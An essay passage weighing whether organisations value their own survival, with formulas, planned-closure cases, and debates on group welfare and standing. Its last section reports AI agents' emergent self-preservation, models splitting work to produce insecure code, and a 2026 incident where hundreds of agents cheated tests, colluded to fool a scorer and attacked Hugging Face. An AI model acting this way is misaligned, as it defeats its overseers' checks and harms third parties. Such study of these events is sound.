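| Recommends closing | 90% | 100 | 1,450 |

The same charity, with the same goal, should resist closure in one case and argue for it in the other. One of Thornley's assumptions is that the agent cares only about the consequences of influencing the decision, not about the act itself. A charity that thought it wrong to sway its donors might say nothing in either case.

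A charity that also wanted to survive for its own sake would choose differently. Its values can be written as

*U* = *G* + λ*S*

where *G* is the number of patients treated, *S* is 1 if the charity survives and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the weight it gives to surviving, measured in patients. If it carries on, *U* is 1,000 + λ. If it hands over, *U* is 1,500. So it refuses if λ is more than 500, and could go either way if λ is exactly 500. A charity that refuses, and understands the offer, values its own continuation at 500 patients or more.

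If a charity accepts, λ is at most 500 but not necessarily zero, because the charity might still have refused a successor that could treat 1,100. Measuring λ more exactly would require varying the offer to see where the answer changed. *G* also has to include everything that the charity's survival does for patients. If the charity expects to treat 600 people whom nobody else would reach in a later epidemic, carrying on is worth 1,600 patients, and it can refuse the offer even if λ is zero.

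The board may also doubt that the successor will do what it says. Omohundro makes a similar point about machines that copy themselves. Copies make the loss of any one machine less serious, but each will usually still protect itself because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Let *q* be the chance that the successor does what it says, and suppose that otherwise it treats nobody. Handing over is then worth 1,500*q* patients, which is more than 1,000 only if *q* is above two-thirds. At *q* = 0.8 it is worth 1,200, so a refusal would show only that λ is at least 200.

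Lastly, the charity may value patients less when someone else treats them. If each of the successor's patients counts as *w* of its own, the charity hands over only when 1,500*qw* exceeds 1,000 + λ. If *w* is a half, even a perfectly reliable successor offers the equivalent of only 750 patients, so the charity refuses even if it places no value on its own survival. Its goal, like the chess robot's, is to do the work itself. This is also a kind of self-regard, but the remedy is different, since such a charity might willingly close once there were no patients left.

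An outsider who sees only the refusal can't separate the effect of λ from those of *q* and *w*. The donors could make the reason clearer by offering guarantees, such as holding the money in trust, having inspectors count the patients, and returning the clinics to the charity if the successor fell short. A board that had refused out of distrust should then change its mind. If it found a new objection each time the donors met the last one, a high λ or a low *w* would be a better explanation than distrust.

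### Organisations that planned their own end

Some organisations have ended while they still had money, supporters or work they could have done, so it is hard to maintain that a group able to act must try to preserve itself.

| Organisation | Began | Ended | Who chose the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julius Rosenwald Fund | 1917 | 1948 | The founder set a limit, and the trustees finished early |
| John M. Olin Foundation | 1953 | 2005 | The founder |
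| Atlantic Philanthropies | 1982 | 2020 | The board, with the founder's support |
| Gates Foundation | 2000 | Planned for 2045 | The founders, with a date announced in 2025 |
| Freedom to Marry | 2003 | 2016 | Its leaders, headed by the founder |

Freedom to Marry campaigned for same-sex marriage in the United States. In June 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples had a right to marry nationwide, and the campaign had closed by the end of February 2016. Its founder, the lawyer Evan Wolfson, said that it had achieved its purpose and that other groups would carry on the wider work, such as winning laws against discrimination.

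Closing after a victory is a severe test of whether a group wants to survive for its own sake. If the campaign's only goal was marriage and the victory was secure, *G* would have been the same whether it closed or carried on, so any λ above zero would have favoured carrying on. The leaders presumably also cared about what their donors and staff could do elsewhere, and that could have outweighed a weak wish to survive, but there is no sign of a strong one.

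A campaign driven only by its goal might have stayed open. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep counting them and checking the count forever, because each check makes success very slightly more certain and it has nothing else to do. A marriage campaign could similarly have kept defending the same-sex marriage ruling. In 2022 Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Supreme Court should reconsider the ruling, and other groups then pressed for the federal law that Congress passed that December to protect such marriages. Freedom to Marry could leave this work to its successors.

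The foundations had different reasons for closing. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, thought that permanent endowments grew bureaucratic and that each generation should meet its own needs. In 1928 he told his trustees to spend everything within 25 years of his death. Charles Feeney, the founder of Atlantic Philanthropies, believed in giving money away during one's lifetime, and in 2002 the board decided to spend the whole endowment. Under its first charter, Bill Gates's foundation was to close several decades after its founders' deaths. He moved the date forward, citing the urgency of present problems as one reason.

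John M. Olin, a manufacturer, feared that later trustees would spend his money on causes he opposed, so he wanted his foundation to close while people who shared his free-market views still ran it. This fits Bostrom's claim that an agent has more reason to protect its goal than its existence.

But these were mostly founders' choices. A limit that a founder sets before there are any staff is evidence of the founder's values, and λ was supposed to measure the group's. The trustees' obedience is some evidence about the group, since they could have asked a court to lift the limit or spent more slowly. Rosenwald died in 1932, so his trustees had until 1957, and they finished nine years early. His fund is probably the table's best example of an organisation choosing its own end, though it was also running out of money. At Atlantic, the board made the formal decision, but Feeney sat on it and had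 wanted this result. Wolfson ran Freedom to Marry from beginning to end, so nobody can tell what it would have done under a successor who had joined for the career.

People also remember these cases because they are unusual. They show that a capable organisation can pursue a goal and then stop, but not how many would. They also suggest that an organisation should decide to stop before people's careers and loyalties depend on its survival.

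### A self as large as its concerns

The successor test assumes that we know where the charity ends and the successor begins. In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) define an agent's boundaries by what it can care about. Thomas Doctor is a scholar of Buddhism, and his co-authors include the biologist Michael Levin. They define *stress* as the gap between how things are and how they would best be for the agent, *care* as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the ability to find ways to relieve it.

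On this account, an agent's self is defined by how far its largest possible goals extend in space and time. Doctor and colleagues call the region those goals cover a cognitive light cone, after the diagrams physicists use to show which events can affect one another. A bacterium can try to manage the sugar around it. A dog can care about more, but probably not about an event a hundred miles away in two months. People can work for things that will happen after they die. The cone covers what an agent can care about, which may extend far beyond its reach.

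A self in this sense can grow by joining others. Many of the body's cells connect through channels called gap junctions, which let signals pass directly between the insides of neighbouring cells. When an injury causes a surge of calcium in one cell, the surge spreads, and because nothing in the calcium identifies where it began, the neighbours react as though they had been injured too. Cells connected this way can hardly cheat one another, and together they can pursue goals that no single cell could represent, such as building a finger. Doctor and colleagues remark that the cells have not become less selfish, but that "the size of the self (to which they are committed) has grown". If the connections fail, cells may become cancerous, going back to multiplying for themselves and treating the rest of the body as their environment.

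This resembles Rousseau's common self, in which damage to one part of a state registers in the others, and it explains how that could happen. If the charity's clinics shared one stock of drugs and one list of patients, a shortage in any valley would affect all of them. The result would still be an ego, only a bigger one, just as a body will sacrifice any number of its cells and fight off whatever it recognises as foreign.

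Buddhist analysis denies that there is a single, lasting individual that has to survive, and traditionally holds that understanding this weakens the urge to benefit oneself at others' expense. A *Bodhisattva* is someone who vows to reach awakening for the sake of all sentient beings. As Doctor and colleagues describe it, the Bodhisattva still perceives a world of separate selves, but no longer sees their own as needing special attention. They care for every apparent individual as strongly as they once cared for themselves alone.

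A collective can widen its concern without losing its ego. The cells in the paper have a larger self, while the Bodhisattva has no privileged one, and the formula for the charity shows why these differ. The range of concern determines which patients count in *G*, while self-regard enters through λ and *w*. A charity could extend its concern to every sick person on Earth, count them equally whoever treats them, and still value its own survival at 600 patients. It would then have a nobler goal but still turn down the better successor. The Buddhist claim is that λ itself should fall, because there is no lasting self for it to attach to.

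Doctor and colleagues suggest that an agent which takes other beings' stress as its own goal necessarily gains a larger boundary, and with it more intelligence, which follows fairly directly from their definitions. But a large boundary does not make an agent kind. An empire that plans to rule a continent for a thousand years has a far larger boundary than a nurse who cares about one ward, and it may monitor its subjects' distress closely in order to control them. Kindness depends on whether an agent wants to relieve others' distress for their sake, which the size of its goals doesn't determine.

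Unlimited concern also poses a problem. According to the paper, goals cease to exist if the self shrinks to a point or extends over every possible state. If a self consists of a boundary, a boundary that encloses everything no longer separates the agent from anything else. Perhaps this is how the enlarged self becomes no self, but an agent without goals could not treat anyone. A vow to keep extending one's concern avoids the problem as long as the extension is never complete.

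A 2025 follow-up, *Selves as Perspectives*, goes further and identifies an agent with a perspective, which differs from other perspectives only in the objects it perceives. Perspectives can be shared and need have no final limit in space or time. The paper suggests that AI could be developed along these lines without the cycles of building up and then transcending a self that mark biological evolution. This would make it much easier for the charity to hand over to a successor. If the successor has the same patients and the same disease in view, the perspective continues, and nothing that deserved to be called the charity's self has been lost. But rivals can also have the same object in view, as when two charities bid for one shipment of drugs. A defender of the theory could reply that each charity also sees its own patients as *ours*, in which case the differences that cause the conflict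 reappear as differences in what the charities perceive.

Both papers propose a way to describe agents and a way to design them. The facts about cells are well supported, but neither those facts nor the definitions establish that an agent built around the vow would lack an ego. In a small test of a related idea, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, prompted the language model GPT-4o to reflect on four Buddhist principles, including care without limits and the loosening of the boundary between self and other, and its score on a safety benchmark improved. That is evidence about how a prompt changes answers, but testing for self-regard would require offering the system a better successor and observing its response.

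Laukkonen and colleagues' reasoning also shifts between the two meanings of wide concern. They write that an AI which understood how beings depend on one another would put everyone's well-being first, as something continuous with its own and *necessary* for it. If that is why it cares, its concern for others still rests on its own good. The forum essay *Superintelligence Alignment Proposal* takes this position openly. It assumes that a superintelligence will want to survive and expresses the hope that it will come to include all life in its idea of itself, partly because a varied living world is good insurance against disaster. Unlike a Bodhisattva, an agent that protects others as insurance has a reason to stop when the burden of protecting them outweighs the benefit to itself.

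Another of the four principles, emptiness, means treating goals and beliefs as provisional. This could help a charity accept its own closure, but it could just as easily lead the charity to replace its purpose and carry on. Founders who want their charity to close would therefore need it to be less attached to its existence than to its goal.

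## Whether a group has interests that can be harmed, 1974 to 2026

A charity that placed no value on its own survival might still lose something by closing. A nurse who willingly dies saving a patient still loses her life. A charity could suffer a similar loss only if it has interests as a group, and its behaviour alone can't show whether it does.

Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, argued that only beings with interests can have rights, because nobody can act on behalf of something that cannot be benefited or harmed. The Taj Mahal's custodians, for example, look after it for the people who value it. In Feinberg's account, interests consist of desires and aims, and wanting something requires at least rudimentary beliefs. A dog has interests because it wants its dinner and expects to find it in the bowl, whereas a tree grows towards the light without believing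 anything and so has none. Feinberg also held that the elephant species has no interests, even though individual elephants can.

Institutions are a harder case. They have charters and officers, and people naturally speak of their rights. Feinberg thought these rights ultimately belonged to individuals acting in official roles. In his view, the United States has interests, but they can be broken down into the interests of its citizens, because it has no wants or beliefs of its own.

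French, and later List and Pettit, rejected that last claim. If the relief charity can believe that the disease has gone, and wanted it gone, then it has what Feinberg thought interests were made of. So anyone who accepts that groups can be agents must either accept that those groups have interests or find a further requirement for having interests that they don't meet, usually phenomenal consciousness.

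### A university dissolved to everyone's benefit

Suppose a university offers better jobs and courses to all the staff and students of a smaller one nearby. They all accept, and the trustees dissolve the smaller university. Every member is better off. Whether the university itself is worse off depends on how a group's good relates to the good of its members, and Wiland's four views of that relation lead to different answers.

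| How the group's good relates to its members' good | A group that the view might fit | Could dissolution harm the university? |
|---|---|---|
| The group has no good of its own | People waiting for a shop to open | No |
| It is a mathematical function of theirs | The population of a town | It depends on the function |
| It depends partly on theirs and partly on something else | An academic department with a mission | Yes, if losing the mission outweighs the members' gains |
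| It does not consist in theirs at all | A firm whose good is the number of widgets it makes | Yes, however well the members do |

On Feinberg's analysis, an institution's good depends only on its members' good, but it is hard to say how. Wiland discusses two proposals that the philosopher Ben Bradley examined. The first adds up the members' well-being, which implies that a billion people with excellent lives are worse off as a group than a large enough number of people whose lives are barely worth living. The second takes the average, which avoids this result. But if 99 people have a well-being of 10 each and one person has 5,000, their average is about 60, so they count as better off as a group than a hundred people who have 50 each.

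The dissolved university raises a further problem because it no longer has members. Their total well-being is zero, which would make closing a disaster, and their average well-being is undefined. If we count the former members instead, closing was a success. None of these measures seems to capture what it would mean for the university itself to lose by closing.

At the other extreme, a widget firm's good may be separate from its workers' good even if the two tend to increase and decrease together. An epidemic that made the workers ill would also harm the firm, but only because sick people make fewer widgets, not because the firm's good consists in their health.

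Wiland also asks whether a member's good can depend on the group's. In American college cross-country, a team has seven runners, but normally only the fastest five count towards its score. In Wiland's example, Arkansas beats Brigham Young, and the sixth runners on both teams run the same time. Brigham Young's sixth runner grew up supporting Arkansas and is just as pleased about its victory as Arkansas's sixth runner. Wiland finds it plausible that the Arkansas runner still gains something the other does not, simply because the Arkansas team is better off.

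If so, we can't say that every member of the university is better off until we have counted how its end affects them as members. But the example may show less. It may be good for a runner to belong to a winning team whether or not winning is good for the team. Wiland makes a similar point about baseball. Playing baseball may be part of someone's good, and nobody can play without a team, but it doesn't follow that the player is better off when the team is.

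### What the university could lose

Theories of welfare differ on what makes a life go well, and Takahashi applies them to groups. Doing so assumes that whatever is ultimately good for a person is also ultimately good for anything else that can have welfare.

According to *hedonism*, only pleasure and pain matter. If the university feels nothing, then dissolving it does not harm it, though people may be sad to see it close. But some hedonists care about *attitudinal* pleasure, which is being pleased that something is the case, and they define this as an attitude, like a belief, rather than a sensation. Takahashi argues that if groups can have desires, they can probably have this attitude too. The university might then be pleased that its graduates find work, and closing it would deprive it of such pleasures in future.

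The simple *desire-satisfaction* theory requires no feelings, only desires that can be fulfilled or frustrated. Suppose a small university has resolved to teach the region's young people well, to finish a dictionary of the local language, and to remain independent. A larger university then absorbs it, teaches better, but abandons the dictionary. The first desire is now better satisfied and the other two are frustrated, so the harm depends on how strongly the small university held each desire.

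The simple theory has the awkward implication that a board could make its university better off with every resolution it passed in favour of something bound to happen, such as the arrival of spring. A more refined theory might count only what a subject would want if it were fully informed. Takahashi thinks that groups would still have welfare under such theories, though someone would have to work out what a fully informed university would want.

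On *objective-list* theories, some things are good for a subject whether or not it wants them. Common examples are achievement, knowledge and virtue. Takahashi thinks that groups can certainly have achievements, and perhaps knowledge and virtue too. If the university closes, it will still have made its past discoveries, but it will make no more. Closing would therefore usually harm it, and would harm it most if it was about to do its best work.

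Patterson (2025), in *The Good Life & Group Agents*, defends a theory of what is good for a group agent, designed specifically for groups. It holds that this good involves the group's capacity to realise its "narrative self-identity" through autonomous action, which roughly means living out its own story by its own decisions. If this is right, it seems to matter who closed the university. Trustees who closed it because they judged that it had done what its founders hoped for might be giving its story a fitting end, whereas a ministry that closed it to save money would be cutting the story short.

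### The case for a conscious country

If only beings that can feel have welfare, most of these losses are not real. Lovett and Riedener argue in *Group agents and moral status* that organisations have no welfare, because welfare requires phenomenal consciousness and organisations lack it. A defender of group welfare has to reject one of those premises.

*If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel 2015) gives the best-known argument that a group can be conscious. Materialists think that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised. Most also think that rabbits are conscious, and would say the same of aliens who behaved much like people but had very different bodies. Schwitzgebel invents two such species. The supersquids are as clever as humans, but their brains are spread among a thousand tentacles, which they can detach and send off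 to hunt. The tentacles keep exchanging signals at the speed of light, so each animal still thinks as one and reports a single stream of experience. The antheads look like woolly mammoths and have ten million insects in place of neurons. They come to Earth, join companies, win elections and love Shakespeare, although none of the insects inside them knows who he is.

Schwitzgebel argues that it would be mere prejudice to deny that aliens are conscious because there are gaps between their parts or because some of the parts are animals. If rabbits are conscious, a spread-out being doesn't have to be very clever to be conscious either. The United States is also a spread-out being that takes in bananas and cars, responds to its surroundings and regulates its own pollution. It doesn't reproduce, but people who stopped reproducing would still be conscious. Schwitzgebel concludes that a materialist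 should think the United States is probably conscious, in addition to the people in it.

A materialist could avoid this conclusion by adopting a rule that no conscious being can be made of other conscious beings. The philosopher Hilary Putnam stipulated such a rule for pain. Ned Block objected that, under this rule, you would stop feeling anything if tiny conscious creatures took over the work of your neurons, even if you behaved and talked exactly as before.

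The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which List uses to argue against group consciousness, has a similar rule. Where one integrated system lies inside another, only the most integrated one is conscious, so a group could become conscious only if its members lost consciousness. Schwitzgebel points out that a large enough election, with enough questions on the ballot, might integrate more information than any voter's brain. One extra postal vote could then make every voter lose consciousness without anybody noticing a change in their behaviour.

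Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, proposes a different principle for ruling out a conscious country. In a reply, *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel objects that the principle seems ad hoc, might not exclude every actual group, and would make a group's consciousness depend on details of how its members work internally.

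Schwitzgebel's imagined aliens give us good reason to think a group *could* be conscious. They give us less reason to think the United States is, because we believe the aliens have experiences mainly because they behave so much like us, and the country resembles a rabbit much less closely than the aliens resemble us. Schwitzgebel thinks the country has all the kinds of properties that materialists usually associate with consciousness, but materialists disagree about which of those properties matter and how much of them a being needs.

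List describes the difficulty using *bridge principles*, which connect how a system works with what, if anything, it feels. We need one because we can describe without contradiction a being that works exactly as a person does but feels nothing, which philosophers call a zombie. In the same way, the facts about how an organisation processes information leave open whether it feels anything. Using integrated information theory as the bridge principle, List finds that existing organisations are probably too loosely connected to feel anything. Kramer (2021), in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, thinks this conclusion is too hasty, because groups could in principle be integrated enough, though their experiences would probably be very unlike those of their members.

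If List is right, a hedonist has no reason to think that dissolving the university harmed it. But nobody has a bridge principle that most philosophers accept.

### Whether a welfare subject has to feel

Takahashi grants for the sake of argument that no group can feel, and attacks the other premise, that welfare requires consciousness. He or she argues partly that the desire and objective-list theories seem to imply that groups have welfare without being conscious. Someone who is sure that feeling is necessary could reply that these theories were only meant for beings that feel, so Takahashi also offers a counterexample.

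Ian is a healthy child until he is five, when brain damage from a car accident leaves him in a vegetative state for thirty years. He recovers and lives normally for five years, then has another accident and spends another thirty years unconscious. He recovers again and has five more healthy years before he dies. We can say that Ian's life was unfortunate for him, so his life as a whole has some level of welfare. But Takahashi doubts that Ian, taken over all 75 years, has the capacity for consciousness, because he lacked it for sixty of them.

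Takahashi thinks Ian's whole life counts because some parts of it do, and uses a twin, Ivan, to argue that those parts are themselves welfare subjects. Ivan is exactly like Ian for the first five years but dies in the first accident. Ivan was clearly a welfare subject. The first five years of Ian seem to have been one too, since later events could not change that. This treats a person as having parts in time, much as a road has parts in space. Takahashi then proposes that a being can have welfare only if it is capable of consciousness *or has a part that has welfare*. Chairs and apples still fail this test, but the university passes because its parts include people.

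One objection is that a whole often lacks the properties of its parts. For example, a house with one solid wall may still fall down. Takahashi answers that the proposal states only a necessary condition for welfare, so it does not imply that every group containing people has welfare. The proposal therefore only removes an obstacle to group welfare, and the positive case still rests on the desire and objective-list theories.

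It is also unclear whether Ian's case refutes the original requirement. A defender could say that a being has lifetime welfare if that same being is capable of consciousness at some point in its life. Ian meets this condition, and the university never does. Takahashi asks why consciousness at some moments should give Ian a level of welfare for his whole life. A fairly natural answer is that the person who enjoyed the good years is the same person who lost the others. Nobody has yet shown that the students' pleasures also belong to the university.

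Takahashi argues separately that groups might have welfare even if hedonism is true. In Takahashi's example, an accident leaves a woman called Daisy able to talk and understand people but unable to feel pleasure or pain, or to want anything. We would say she is worse off than before. If hedonism is true, her welfare is now zero, whereas a chair has no welfare at all. Perhaps a group's welfare is always zero too. But then dissolving the university would not make it worse off.

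The revised requirement also implies that if unfeeling machines gradually replaced everyone in the charity while its aims and procedures stayed the same, the charity would stop being a welfare subject when the last person left. This is odd because, on the desire theory, what was good for the charity never depended on what its members felt. Either the theory needs a reason why members' feelings matter to the charity's own good, or the requirement is still too strict.

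### What people owe to organisations

People who doubt that organisations have welfare may still feel that an organisation can be wronged. Lovett and Riedener begin with four cases. Goldman Sachs demands the vote, and a lawyer for Standard Oil argues that nobody may break up the company because it has a right to life. Both claims seem absurd. But an academic who signs a contract to set up a course at Oxford and then goes on holiday seems to wrong the university. Someone who had a happy childhood at the Galveston Orphans Home seems to owe it gratitude, and perhaps money, when it is about to go bankrupt.

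These debts can't all be owed to particular people. The staff who raised the child may have left long ago, or may have done no more than their jobs required, and a gift to the present staff would not repay the orphanage. But if we owe things to organisations because they are rational agents, Goldman Sachs should apparently get a vote too. If we owe things only to beings with welfare, and organisations have none, Oxford has no claim either.

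Lovett and Riedener's solution is that people have an interest in taking part in successful group action. Running a good restaurant with friends is worth more to someone than cooking well and having friends separately. If an academic breaks a contract with Oxford, this spoils something its present members are doing together, so they have a claim that the academic keep it. Compensation should go to the university because that helps them carry on. John D. Rockefeller had this kind of interest in Standard Oil, but its customers and competitors had weightier interests in breaking it up. People have this interest only if they take part willingly, so an enslaved chef gains nothing from the restaurant's success.

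This explains a good deal without giving organisations moral standing, and it fits the normative individualism that List and Pettit defend. In the case of the dissolved university, nobody seems to have a complaint, because the staff and students now take part in a more successful one.

But if everybody who works at the orphanage now disliked it and stayed only for the wages, they would not have the kind of interest in its success that Lovett and Riedener describe. The former orphan would still seem to owe it something. The interests of the children who live there now don't seem to explain this debt, because a gift to any other orphanage could help children just as much, and Lovett and Riedener themselves think that the debt is to this one.

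In 2019 the philosopher Kenneth Silver argued for the opposite view, that corporations have moral standing of their own. Silver thinks that humans are badly placed to judge whether a corporation is conscious and should stay open to the possibility because the moral stakes are high. A corporation's standing need not include human rights, since its interests may lie less in life and liberty than in protecting its assets and paying its shareholders.

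In *Do Corporations Deserve Moral Consideration?* (*Acta Analytica*, 2025), Vaidya agrees that corporations have moral standing but denies that sentience, the capacity to feel, is the reason. Vaidya bases standing on computational intelligence tied to preferences, which corporations have. This avoids the dispute about what companies feel. But the same basis would presumably give some standing to a chess program that preferred winning to losing, unless Vaidya can explain why that preference is the wrong kind.

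In *Zombies Incorporated*, Leffler argues that corporations can't have the same standing as people, because it is permissible to treat them much worse. Few people think a company should have the vote. If a coal company pollutes heavily and spreads lies about the climate, a government may shut it down, but nobody may kill a driver who does equal damage. Leffler also imagines a president who must settle a dispute over a 5 per cent pay rise. The workers want the money to live better, and the companies want to invest it. Both sides would get equal satisfaction from winning, and nothing else depends on the result. Leffler thinks the president should obviously side with the workers.

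These examples show that we give corporations less weight than people, but we might do so out of prejudice. Leffler replies that the judgments are widely shared and concern several parts of morality, so they are more likely to be right than any theory of corporate minds that conflicts with them. Schwitzgebel's aliens are a reason for caution, since most people might also give a supersquid less weight than a person. The pay dispute is also compatible with corporate welfare counting for something, because the president should choose the workers even if a company's satisfaction mattered almost as much as a worker's.

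Leffler's explanation is that corporations are zombies, which only appear to have minds. In this view, real mental states are ones that a being could in principle experience, so an unfeeling corporation has no desires, only something that works like them. This objection applies to Vaidya's preferences as well as Takahashi's desire-satisfaction argument. The dispute about group welfare thus depends partly on whether a desire is anything that plays a certain role in guiding action, as List and Pettit believe, or must also be something its owner could feel.

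Leffler still allows corporations a lesser status, like that of an ancient tree or a pyramid. He thinks we should take notice of such things, but that our own interests may decide how we treat them. He adds that we can hold companies responsible as a kind of bluff, as parents do with small children, because it may improve their behavior.

In *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, Collins starts from the premise that groups really can deserve blame. A complex machine can gather evidence, judge what should be done and choose accordingly, but Collins thinks we can't properly blame it, because it feels nothing. So if we can blame a group, it must have something like feeling, which Collins argues it gets from its members. Collins concludes that groups can have a few moral rights that aren't justified merely by other people's interests, although these rights depend on what people think and do.

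Leffler objects that if a company felt fear or shame through its staff, it ought to matter as much as a frightened human being, yet harsh punishments for companies don't trouble us. They do trouble people when the staff will suffer. Perhaps counting what the staff feel already includes everything such a company feels. To give the company an extra claim, Collins would need to explain why the same distress should count twice.

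### Having interests and pursuing them

If the objective-list theory is right and the relief charity is a welfare subject, closing may deprive it of future achievements. Even so, the charity might not resist closure, just as the nurse who died for a patient had a great deal to lose. It might not even give the loss any weight, because λ, the weight on its own survival in the formula for its values, can be zero however much it stands to lose.

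A group can also pursue its survival without benefiting from it. If hedonism is true and companies feel nothing, a company that spends millions fighting a takeover is no better off for winning. It pursues its own survival as an end in itself, and that goal guides what it does, but it gains no more from surviving than a computer virus gains from copying itself. A cynic who is right that organisations try to preserve themselves might still be wrong to assume that they benefit from it.

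Takahashi suggests that a group's welfare might also *justify* some of its partiality. If a state is better off when its citizens are, its own interests could help explain why it is permitted to favour them over foreigners. This would partly defend Niebuhr's selfish nations. But a person's self-interest does not justify taking a neighbour's land, and it is hard to see why a state's should.

Desire theories make it harder to separate having interests from pursuing them. Suppose the charity wants only that patients recover, and it closes so that a successor can treat 1,500 of them instead of 1,000. On the simple desire theory, closing is good for the charity because it gets what it most wants. The charity may even keep benefiting after it closes, if interests can outlive their owner, as Feinberg thought a dead person's interest in their reputation could. A charity could then never sacrifice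 itself by doing what it most wanted, and the same would be true of the nurse.

Some philosophers avoid this result by counting only desires that concern the subject's own life. The nurse wanted to live as well as to save her patient, so her death was still a loss to her. On this version of the theory, a charity that wants nothing for itself has no welfare, so closing can't harm it. It would have interests that could be harmed if its founders had given it a final self-regarding goal. On an objective-list theory, the charity might have something to lose even without that goal, though it would never act to prevent the loss.

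## Groups of AI agents that organised themselves, 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents formed a group on OpenAI's computers, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out a task by itself. Within days the group had coordinators, rules about who could change what, and at least one member that wrote "We should obey collective". Nobody had decided whether to give the group a goal of surviving, as the founders of a charity can do for their charity.

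### Capabilities and goals

A year earlier, Hammond, Chan and colleagues had warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that a group of AI agents might acquire capabilities or goals that none of its members had. They describe an experiment with two language models, one skilled but unwilling to do harmful work, the other weaker but less likely to refuse. Used separately, each wrote code with a security hole in less than 3 per cent of attempts. Splitting the job between them raised this to 43 per cent. The pair had an *emergent capability*, but its goal came from the person who divided up the work.

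An *emergent goal* is one that a group pursues although no member would pursue it alone. Hammond and colleagues give self-preservation as an example. An agent working by itself might finish its task without trying to stay switched on. But if several agents come to rely on one another, each has a reason to keep the others running, and the group may protect itself. This self-preservation would be instrumental, because the agents would be protecting the group for the sake of their tasks.

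In 2025 Hammond and colleagues called the possibility of AI agents forming a collective agent "somewhat speculative". They knew of no example made up of advanced AI agents, though simple robots modelled on termites had built large structures without central coordination.

A group's capabilities are easier to detect than its goals. Seeing a group do something proves that it can, but to know its goals, we also need to know what it would have done in other circumstances.

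### When several agents count as one

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a mathematical test based on this idea. A group counts as a collective agent if treating it as a single rational agent with a goal predicts its behaviour. List and Pettit accept a similar but informal test from Dennett.

Their test compares two models. The detailed model contains every member and describes how each would respond if the circumstances or the other members changed. The simple model replaces several members with one agent. A researcher also needs two translations: τ, which turns a result in the detailed model into a result in the simple one, and ω, which does the same for changes that somebody might make, such as altering what a member wants. The simple model is a valid *abstraction* if, for every change *y* that the translation covers,

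τ(results of *y* in the detailed model) = results of ω(*y*) in the simple model.

If the single agent in the simple model also responds rationally to some goal, the group counts as a collective agent with that goal. Even a stone behaves like an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its policy changes with its circumstances. This condition is close to Pettit's requirement of flexibility.

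A common design for learning systems shows how a whole can have a goal that its parts lack. One part, the critic, tries only to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the other, the actor, tries only to choose the action the critic rates highest. Suppose pressing a red button brings a reward 30 per cent of the time and a blue one 60 per cent. An accurate critic rates them 0.3 and 0.6, so the actor presses blue. If somebody swaps the odds, the critic changes its ratings and the actor switches to red. Neither part aims at the reward, but together they respond to every such change as a single agent that wanted the reward would.

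The test can also measure how closely a group resembles one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. The table compares their average error with the error from assuming no change.

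| How each country decides | Error when treated as one agent | Error when assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| It maximises its citizens' total satisfaction | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| It adopts the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A citizen drawn at random decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

A country behaves much like an agent with a stable goal under the first two rules. Treating it as one agent is worse than useless under the third, because its behaviour depends on who is drawn, whereas a permanent dictator would presumably be easier to predict.

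Two agents can share a goal without forming a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with a game like the one about the two nurses who lost radio contact. Two individually rational nurses may both end up in the small village, but a single agent directing them would always choose the large one. Modelling the nurses as two agents therefore gives different results from modelling them as one, so they don't form a collective agent. They would if each assumed, when choosing, that the other would adapt to her choice.

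The test concerns only behaviour, so it can't reveal whether a group feels anything. It is also less suited to agents that are still organising themselves than to agents that have settled into a stable pattern. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying it to groups of language-model agents but have not yet done so. To apply it to the July group, a researcher would have to know how the agents would have behaved under different conditions, but the records cover only what they did.

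### The message board of July 2026

Those records are nevertheless unusually detailed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined them for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged on an improvised message board.

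OpenAI had given each agent a computer-security test. A design flaw made many of the tests impossible to pass in the intended way, and agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out the answers to their tests, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents then worked together to find a way to fool the scorer. About 700 eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

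The agents developed conventions as they went along. They gave themselves names and addressed messages to one another. One agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. A few hours later another agent set one up, apparently independently, and the practice spread. Agents also claimed ownership of shared work, and used the words HOLD and VETO to stop others from interfering with it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some began signing their messages so that others could check who had sent them.

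Some agents took these rules seriously. In one team, only the owner of a shared file was supposed to replace it. The file disappeared and the owner did not answer. A teammate had a copy but hesitated, and wrote, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" The teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. On another occasion, an agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request data, and dropped the idea when one of them vetoed it as manipulative. But another agent allowed only about forty seconds for a veto before going ahead with a risky plan, and some ignored the rules.

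Some agents coordinated the work of others, but no single agent was in charge. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer, which had the same test and could use more computing power. The newcomer wrote that it should delegate and "not own everything". While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that could be traced back to the newcomer. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

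### What members gave up for the group

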